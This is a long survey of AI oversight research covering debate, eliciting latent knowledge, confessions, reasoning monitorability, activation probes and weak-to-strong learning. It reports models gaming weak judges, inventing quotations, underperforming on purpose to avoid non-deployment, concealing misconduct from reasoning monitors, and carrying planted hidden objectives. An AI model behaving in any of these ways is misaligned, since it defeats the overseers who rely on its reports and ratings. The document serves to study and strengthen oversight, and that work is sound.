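An honest debater can provably win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if slight changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't change its conclusion. The argument that a number is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a divisor is unstable. If each range is certain to contain no divisor, the number is prime, but if each has only a 99.9% chance of containing none, the number may well not be prime. The game therefore stops a dishonest Alice from winning with this argument, but an honest Alice who has found a real prime would need a different proof. The judge must also be able to settle the smallest claims correctly.

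In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to test the whole protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still found that the incentives went wrong.

### The experiments from 2022 to 2024

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. They typically assign the model the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF.

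Most of the early experiments used the QuALITY reading test. The debaters could read the story, and in some versions software verified their quotations. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in 2022, and Julian Michael and colleagues published *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* in 2023. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models, and Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic.

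| Experiment | Judges | What the judges could not see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish (2022) | People | Nothing, but they had little time to read the story | One or two turns of debate did not make them more accurate |
| Michael (2023) | People | The whole story | Debate beat consultancy when people debated, but not when GPT-4 did |
| Khan (2024) | People and AI models | The whole story | Debate helped both, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive |
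| Kenton (2024) | AI models weaker than the debaters | The story in some tasks, nothing in others | Small gains over consultancy, but no consistent gain over a judge answering alone when nothing was hidden |

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) discusses the disagreement between the first two rows. In the 2023 experiment, the judges could not read the story, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate should end, so the debates ran longer. The last row suggests another explanation for the successes, which is that debaters who quote from a hidden story give the judge missing facts. That is useful, but a rater who can see a model's whole program needs help checking it. Two studies in 2026 tested debate without hiding anything from the judge.

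### People who changed their minds

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. For example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only paid for research into them. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were people recruited online with no expertise in the subject. They chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

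The study involved 507 people in five versions of the experiment. The headline result comes from the version in the first row:

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
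| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The last two rows show accuracy before the discussions started. Only the first of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would have given about 46 right answers, so the group started unusually low and some of the rise was probably chance. Groups of this size are also too small to establish that the 9-point difference between debate and consultancy after the exchange is real. But accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate and didn't rise with consultancy, so debate probably helped these judges, though by less than the measured 16 points.

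People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In the combined data from two of the debate groups, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A project could therefore train mainly on confident verdicts, but it would need many more judges, because only 27.6% of judgements had a confidence of 85 or more.

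Combining people's votes after the debate also raised accuracy, from 43.1% to 62.5% with majority voting and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI judges benefited much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a change that narrowly missed statistical significance) and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate gave them little new information. They also instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Among these judges, debate lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These judges were told to keep to an assigned viewpoint but also to change it for a good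 enough reason, so the results partly reflect how each model handled that conflict.

The study also gives some support to using a varied jury. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer during discussion 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, but the judges in those panels also had different personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

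The statements were simple facts that no outside expert had checked. The experiment was also a fairly mild test of debate, because nobody had trained the debaters to win. Persuasion may become a bigger problem with stronger models. Earlier research at Anthropic, which Carro and colleagues cite, found that larger, more capable Claude models were more persuasive. This is most worrying when the judge hears only one side. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Debate gives both sides the same persuasive skill, so it fails only if that skill helps a liar more than an honest opponent. The experiment did not measure how often that would happen with debaters trained to exploit human judges.

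### When a single critique is enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used code and logic puzzles to test whether debate helps an AI judge produce better training labels. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees, and both argue their case before a weaker judge that can see the problem and the answer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends an answer it chose itself. This is a fairer comparison than forcing a consultant to argue for something it believes is false.

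The judges' score was macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each combines the share of those answers the judge identified with how often the judge was right when labelling an answer that way. If 60% of answers are right and a judge approves everything, the judge's accuracy is 60%, but the two scores are 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.375.

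| Debater → judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked the work itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
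| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

Macro-F1 can exaggerate gains of this sort. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses scores 0.50 by approving half of them but about 0.40 by approving nine in ten. Judges in consultancy tend to approve too many answers, so debate would raise the score even if it only made them more suspicious. But in the three successful pairings, approvals of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while rejections of right answers stayed about the same. General suspicion would have led the judges to reject more right answers too, so they did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

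Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A project that only needs a label for each answer can therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

Elasky and colleagues propose a check that predicts when debate will help. It needs a set of problems with known answers:

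1. Have the judge mark the proposer's answers without hearing from anyone else.
2. Have the critic mark the same answers. If the critic does not score clearly higher than the judge, debate has nothing to add.
3. Read a sample of the judge's verdicts. The judge should be working through the problem and testing the critic's objection. If it only summarises what the critic said, expect no gain.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once the critic had spoken. The more obvious comparison, whether a model marks answers better than it solves problems, wrongly predicted success for these two, because it held in all five pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Because the two conditions held or failed together, the data also can't show whether both are necessary.

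In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. Judges who gain this much from a critic depend on its honesty. Here the critic had no incentive to be dishonest because the researchers didn't train it. They measured label quality but did not train a model on the labels.

### Training models to debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a language model to debate QuALITY questions against copies of itself, a method called self-play. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate as the model learned to debate. This showed that training a model to win debates can help a judge, but the model learned to argue for the answers it was given rather than to find better ones.

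Two projects in 2026 trained models to produce their own answers in mathematics, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Wells and colleagues found that the solver's answers kept improving even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that the model Wells's team used could already solve most of the problems, so that team had limited how much it could reason. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used harder problems in their own experiment, similar to those in a national competition for American school students.

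One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

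For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the same judge but no critic. Its reward rose, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. It learned to insert comments in its solutions that were falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the model did not develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts continued to track whether its solutions were correct.

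| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so it helps to have a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

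These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, fixed this. However, they also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

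The rewards also overrode the instructions. Bob's standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, so he learned to attack almost everything, sometimes by quibbling about the wording of the problem. The same effect helped the developers when they told Alice to give wrong answers. She gradually learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that was the easier way to win.

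The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and falsely claim that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to its level with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' findings on rebuttals. A rebuttal is therefore probably worthwhile only when the judge is too weak to catch a bluff without one.

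It isn't clear how much competition between the models helps. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues got no improvement from a critic that did not learn during training, and concluded that the two roles must train together. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. They found that critiques improved the answers, but optimising the critic as well added little. If that also holds in full training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching it to mislead the judge.

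All of these training experiments used AI judges or questions with clear answers. Kenton and colleagues' judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so after finding a faulty step it might still have to solve the problem itself. This removes much of the advantage that debate should give. They also trained a critic with the true answers to see whether it could learn to convince the judge of them. The critic learned to do this slowly, although the same model quickly became good at recognising correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to reliably reward a critic for being right.

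## Finding out what the model knows by questioning it and examining its internals

A critic or debate opponent can report only what it has worked out about an answer. The model that wrote the answer may know more, for example that it built a table to pass the visible tests, so a rater might ask it. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the most common approach is some form of asking the model what it thinks. But if raters reward the replies they believe, the model learns to give believable replies, which may be false.

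### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many plans for one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the video. If a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe.

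The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, because otherwise it could not predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The owner needs that information. More cameras would help for a while, but a cleverer plan could defeat those too, and Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on the owner's sensors staying ahead of the owner's own AI system.

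They therefore add a reporter, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and anyone can see what happened. They hope that it will then answer honestly in the hard cases. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** looks up the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words that people use.
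- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

If a thief openly walks out with the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. If a plan would remove the diamond but fool every viewer, the translator still answers that it is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. The training data contains no cases of this second kind, because nobody could label them correctly.

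Raters' mistakes make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 easy videos and get 100 wrong. A perfect translator's answers will differ from 100 of the labels, while a perfect simulator's will match them all, so training selects for the simulator.

### A fix that fails

Someone could operate the vault by hand and try to fool the people watching, then label the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits one. The observers think of three others, check those, and conclude that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this label wrong, while the translator gets it right.

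However, a reporter could pass this test by checking for all one hundred weaknesses. It would then simulate the best reasoning a person could do about the video and catch every trick a human operator could invent. It would still miss a plan that relies on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. A more capable AI system could find such a plan, but the operator could never demonstrate one for the training data.

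Critics, debate and splitting up tasks would help the operator understand more. But Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods worked perfectly, the model could still know things the operator doesn't, because training a network to make good predictions may be cheaper than any process that explains the same knowledge to people. A future version of the protein program AlphaFold, for instance, might cost far less to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A developer who could afford only the first would have a model that knows things about folding that no person knows.

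Other proposals try to penalise the human simulator directly. The simulator uses only the predicted video, so one idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the simulator can use that internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answer questions about that situation. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more honest.

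These arguments concern the worst case, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The arguments show that raters' labels cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but not that today's models are human simulators. Optimists argue that a language model has already learned from its training text what honest reporting looks like, so feedback only has to strengthen that pattern and can work despite some bad labels. Sceptics reply that models tolerate random errors in labels but learn the errors that raters share. Pre-training also gives a model far more practice at predicting what a person would write than at describing its own internal state. To make progress on this dispute, researchers need experiments in which they know what the model knows.

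### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers, the developer sends a message asking for a confession. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

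A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. Scoring a confession does not require knowing whether the model actually broke an instruction, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks that have no answer key.

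*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not deceive this judge too. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Training then favours the trick. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show the judge how it did so. In general, let a be the probability that the judge accepts an honest admission, and b the probability that it accepts a false denial. Training favours honesty when a > b, even if the judge is often fooled.

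The argument depends on how easily the judge can recognise the fault once the model has pointed it out. Some invented probabilities illustrate this:

| What the model did | Judge accepts an admission (a) | Judge accepts a denial (b) | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the test answers in a short program | 95% | 50% | Admission |
| Hid them in a data file of a large project | 90% | 85% | Admission, by a small margin |
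| Exploited an effect that the judge cannot follow | 40% | 97% | Denial |

The last row is another instance of the diamond problem. A model could also admit a trivial fault and leave out the serious one, and a judge who never notices the serious fault would score the confession as complete. Heavy penalties for omissions help only if the judge sometimes discovers them.

### What the confession experiments found

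OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That wording implies a share of all responses, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of responses, and 44% if it did so in 10%. A project that uses confessions should report the share of actual violations that the model failed to confess.

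In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting these violations in the answers, but the confessions it scored became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. This supports the argument about a and b, but only for a fault that anyone can check by counting.

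Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, where earlier it had often only expressed uncertainty. One test was an exception. The researchers told the model that they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it admitted to submitting wrong answers but often didn't explain that it was trying to stay under the limit.

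A rater could use a confession as a list of things to check. For the median program with the stored table, a good confession would report that the program should work on any list, that it doesn't, and that it passes the visible tests by looking them up. The rater could confirm this by trying 9, 1, 5. When a confession reports no faults, the rater learns much less, because the model may not have recognised its mistake. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed cases to such confusion or to ambiguous instructions. Confessions also follow a fixed set of questions, so a model might answer them all honestly without mentioning a problem that none of them covers.

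### Testing self-reports on planted secrets

Researchers can test a questioning method on models whose secrets they planted, since they know what those models are hiding. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. It then instructed the models to pursue a harmful hidden objective alongside a user's task, and questioned them. Detection scored an F1 of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. The retrained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details.

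Admitting small errors therefore carried over to admitting something more serious, a kind of generalisation that the diamond problem gives reason to doubt. But the hidden objective came from the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it had read. Reporting a habit it learned in training is probably harder.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes testing on models that already withhold facts, so the test doesn't rely on secrets that researchers invented. After the model responds, the questioner asks whether its response contained false statements or left out key facts. A grader then labels the reply "confession", "no confession" or "other". The grader uses "no confession" if the model defends its response as complying with its policies, and "other" if it refuses to assess the response. Keeping refusals separate is useful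 because a refusal at least alerts the rater to a possible problem, whereas a confident denial misleads them.

A model can also confess to something it hasn't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned 14 models with planted quirks in three ways, and confession rates varied greatly with both the quirk and the wording. As a control, the researchers questioned a student model that had learned from a harmless teacher. The student described specific, alarming goals about maximising engagement and collecting data, although nobody had planted any, and the details depended largely on the question.

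A project that questions its model about a suspected fault should put the same questions to a comparison model without that fault. Suppose the questions draw confessions from 40% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. If the project had put the chance of a fault at 10%, a confession should raise that only to about 13%. The questioning has failed if it draws confessions from sound models nearly as often as from faulty ones, or if a small change in wording reverses the answer.

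### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can reveal things that a rater didn't think to ask about, and nothing pushes the model to make it look honest as long as developers don't train on it. Barak and colleagues compared reasoning with confessions by giving a monitor, a second model that looks for bad behaviour, the reasoning, the confession, or both. In many of their tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. Several of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a model would not naturally confess as a fault.

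Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's reasoning reveals what led to its answer, even when nobody knows the correct answer. They add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and compare the model's answers with and without it. Suppose the model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 60% with it. Then roughly two-thirds of the B answers given with the hint depend on it. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only a quarter of those B answers, it often omits the real cause.

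Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the results show why a rater should treat suspicious reasoning as stronger evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose 10% of programs contain hard-coded test answers. If the model's reasoning reveals this 80% of the time, a program whose reasoning looks clean has about a 2% chance of being hard-coded. If the reasoning reveals it only 25% of the time, the chance is almost 8%. In either case, reasoning that openly discusses storing the test answers is a good reason to reject the program.

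### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra, the company's new flagship, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a monitor answered a question about what it had done. The researchers already knew the right answer. The monitor saw only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The score is high only if the monitor both detects the behaviour in question when it occurs and raises no alarm when it doesn't, so a monitor that raised an alarm every time would score zero.

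When the monitor could see only the reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. In three sets of tasks, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers compared longer passages of equal length. It remained in two others, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning looked like an independent argument.

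When GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden shortcut in a coding task, it tended to describe the shortcut openly as a way around the constraint, whereas Astra often described it as an ordinary way to organise code. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. However, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In two test sets, this was because Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often. A rater should therefore read the answer alongside the reasoning, since either may contain something the other lacks.

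Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. The researchers told the models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, while solving a problem. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When the researchers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, it described a sunlit desk and a mug in its reasoning and still answered correctly. When they told it to hide misconduct or deliberate underperformance, it evaded some monitors that caught Sol.

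In its own evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that each model has an even chance of solving without written reasoning. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries meant for outside users were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, so an outside rater might have nothing to read.

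OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. When the researchers asked it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during a programming job, a monitor with full access always noticed. Written reasoning therefore remains useful evidence about tasks the model cannot do without it. Based on the institute's estimate, this category appears to be shrinking, so a project should measure which of its tasks each new model still needs written reasoning to do. If the model does a task equally well with the reasoning switched off, a rater can learn little from the absence of suspicious reasoning on that task.

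The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train on the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, doubts the second claim because Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The company names confessions and monitoring of internal activations as possible replacements.

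### Probes trained on labelled examples

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest probe computes one score from such a list:

s = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, record the activations for each, and choose w and b so that right answers score near 1. Shi and colleagues built the probes for their routing experiments this way, reading activations from the middle layer at the last word of each answer. They used a small open model because outsiders cannot see the activations of most leading models.

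A rater would see the probe's score as a warning. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a fault that the model recognises, and the probe catches 90% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of the others. Among 1,000 answers, it flags 18 faulty ones and 49 sound ones, so about 27% of its warnings are correct. The warnings are useful for choosing which answers to send to an expert, but a warning alone is a poor reason to reject an answer. Using the score as a training signal is also risky because the model may learn to avoid the probe.

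The probe's labels can cause the diamond problem again. If people label only cases they understand, "this answer is true" and "a rater would think this answer is true" fit the labels equally well. A sandwiching test can separate them. In the invented code project, raters approved 200 programs that failed the hidden tests. The researchers could leave those programs out of the probe's training data and then score them with the probe. If most of them score high, either the probe has learned the raters' opinion or the model itself believes the programs work. In both cases, the raters should not rely on the probe to catch their mistakes.

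### Probes trained without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to avoid human labels. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for both. Exactly one of the two statements is true. If p⁺ is the probe's score for the "yes" version and p⁻ its score for the "no" version, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

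The first term makes the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second rules out the useless solution of scoring both at one half. Burns and colleagues found that such a probe was on average slightly more accurate than the model's own answers. Because the probe is trained without human judgments of what is true, the method seemed a promising way around the limits of human raters.

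In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many properties besides truth satisfy this condition. For any yes-or-no property of a question, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the scores add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is exactly zero. The property could be whether the answer is true, whether a rater would believe the answer, or whether the question mentions a banana. The loss is the same for all of them, so the outcome depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

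Experiments confirmed this. The probe learned to detect random, irrelevant words when researchers added them to the text, and a fictional character's opinion when they added that instead. A rater who trusted such a probe might mistake somebody's opinion for the model's knowledge.

A team can repeat these checks on its own probe without knowing the right answers. It can add an irrelevant word or a stated opinion to a random half of the questions and see whether the probe's scores change. It can also train the probe several times from different starting points. If the probes disagree on many questions, at most one of them can be tracking the truth. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all of them might have found the same wrong property.

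### Models built to answer wrongly

A more direct test requires a model that gives a wrong answer while knowing the right one. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues built such models by training them to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They could then train a probe on prompts without "Bob" and check whether it still identified the right answer on prompts with "Bob", where the model answered wrongly.

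Probes usually detected what the model knew even when its output was untruthful, especially in the network's middle layers. Measured by how well its scores separated right answers from wrong ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The 75% figure matters more for oversight, because raters can label easy questions but need help with hard ones.

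These results show that a model's internals can represent the right answer when its output is wrong. However, the models studied had learned to switch between two behaviours on a cue, which may make the right answer unusually easy to find. A model that absorbed its raters' mistakes over a long training run might not separate "true" from "what raters accept" as clearly. A more realistic test could reward a model for fooling raters, as Wen and colleagues did with programs, and then check whether a probe trained beforehand still recognises wrong answers. If the probe's accuracy falls as raters' approval rises, it is becoming less reliable when raters most need it.

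### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Some researchers now train a second language model to take the first model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues described a general version called an activation oracle. It could recover information that fine-tuning had added to a model, such as facts about a person or a harmful tendency, even when the text being processed contained none of it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model fine-tuned in this way.

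A rater could apply such a reader to the model's internals from when it wrote the stored table and ask why the table was there. If the reply mentions the visible tests, the rater knows to try other lists. Such a reader is the closest existing tool to the reporter in the diamond story, because it could reveal reasons that the model never wrote down.

The reader also has that reporter's weakness. Developers train it on questions whose answers they know, and where they do not know the answer, it may give the explanation a person would expect. Because it is a language model, it can also produce a fluent reply from the wording of the question alone. To measure this, a project could give the reader activations from an unaltered model or an unrelated text and ask the same question. If the reader still replies that the table was there to pass the tests, it is guessing.

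A reader that sometimes guesses is still useful to raters when its replies lead to something they can check themselves, like the result for 9, 1, 5. Otherwise, they would have to rely on how often the reader had been right about planted secrets. Those secrets would need to resemble any that the model might really have, and nobody can yet confirm that they do.

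## Checking that a model succeeds for the right reasons

A model should earn high ratings because its work is good, but it can also earn them by learning what misleads its raters or by taking a shortcut, such as memorising the answers to the visible tests. Questioning the model or reading its activations can suggest why it gave an answer. Its behaviour is separate evidence, which a project can collect without trusting anything the model reports. Behaviour can show whether the model does good work or only earns high ratings, but only in cases where the two don't go together.

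### Tests on which the explanations disagree

Suppose that a coding model's ratings rose during training. Either it learned to write working programs, or it learned to write programs that raters approve. These explanations make different predictions in only one kind of case:

| | It learned to write working programs | It learned to write programs that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters would notice a fault** | Its programs work | Its programs work |
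| **Raters would miss a fault** | Its programs work | Its programs often fail |

The project would gain nothing by collecting more ratings of the kind in the top row. There are at least three ways to reach the bottom row.

A project can change its hidden tests to check whether a model has fitted its programs to them. Suppose the model's programs pass 95% of the original tests but only 60% of new tests with different inputs. The model has probably fitted its programs to the original tests, but the new ones may also be harder. To check, the project can run programs written by people on both sets. If their pass rate drops from 95% to 90%, difficulty explains about 5 points of the model's 35-point drop.

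**Reversing the user's stated opinion.** The project asks each factual question twice, once from a user who believes the answer is A and once from a user who believes it is B. A model that answers from what it knows gives the same answer both times. Answers vary by chance, so the project should also ask each question twice in identical words. If the answers differ on 18% of questions when the opinion is reversed and on 4% when the wording is identical, the stated opinion accounts for about 14 percentage points. This works only for questions of fact, because on a question of taste the user's opinion is useful information.

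**Remove a known blind spot.** Raters who cannot read code often miss bugs that appear only on unusual inputs. The project can give them a tool that runs each program on random inputs, then have them rate programs from before and after training. Some invented approval rates show what to look for:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without the tool | 70% | 80% |
| Raters with the tool | 60% | 55% |

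Training seemed to improve the programs by ten points, but raters who can see the bugs think it made them worse by five.

A model can also fail one of these tests because it lacks the skill, so each test compares two matched versions of the same task. Passing is evidence only about the blind spot that the test removes, and someone has to think of that blind spot before they can test for it.

### When a strong model learns from a weaker one

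A model trained on flawed ratings might learn the task anyway. It has probably seen many examples of the task in pre-training, so the ratings may only have to indicate which of its abilities the developer wants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human rater:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its labels contained many mistakes.
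2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap the student recovered, using the small model's accuracy as the baseline. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would score 0%, and one that matched the copy trained on correct answers would score 100%.

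Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when student and supervisor were close in size, and almost none when the supervisor was very small. Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there and almost never more than 20%.

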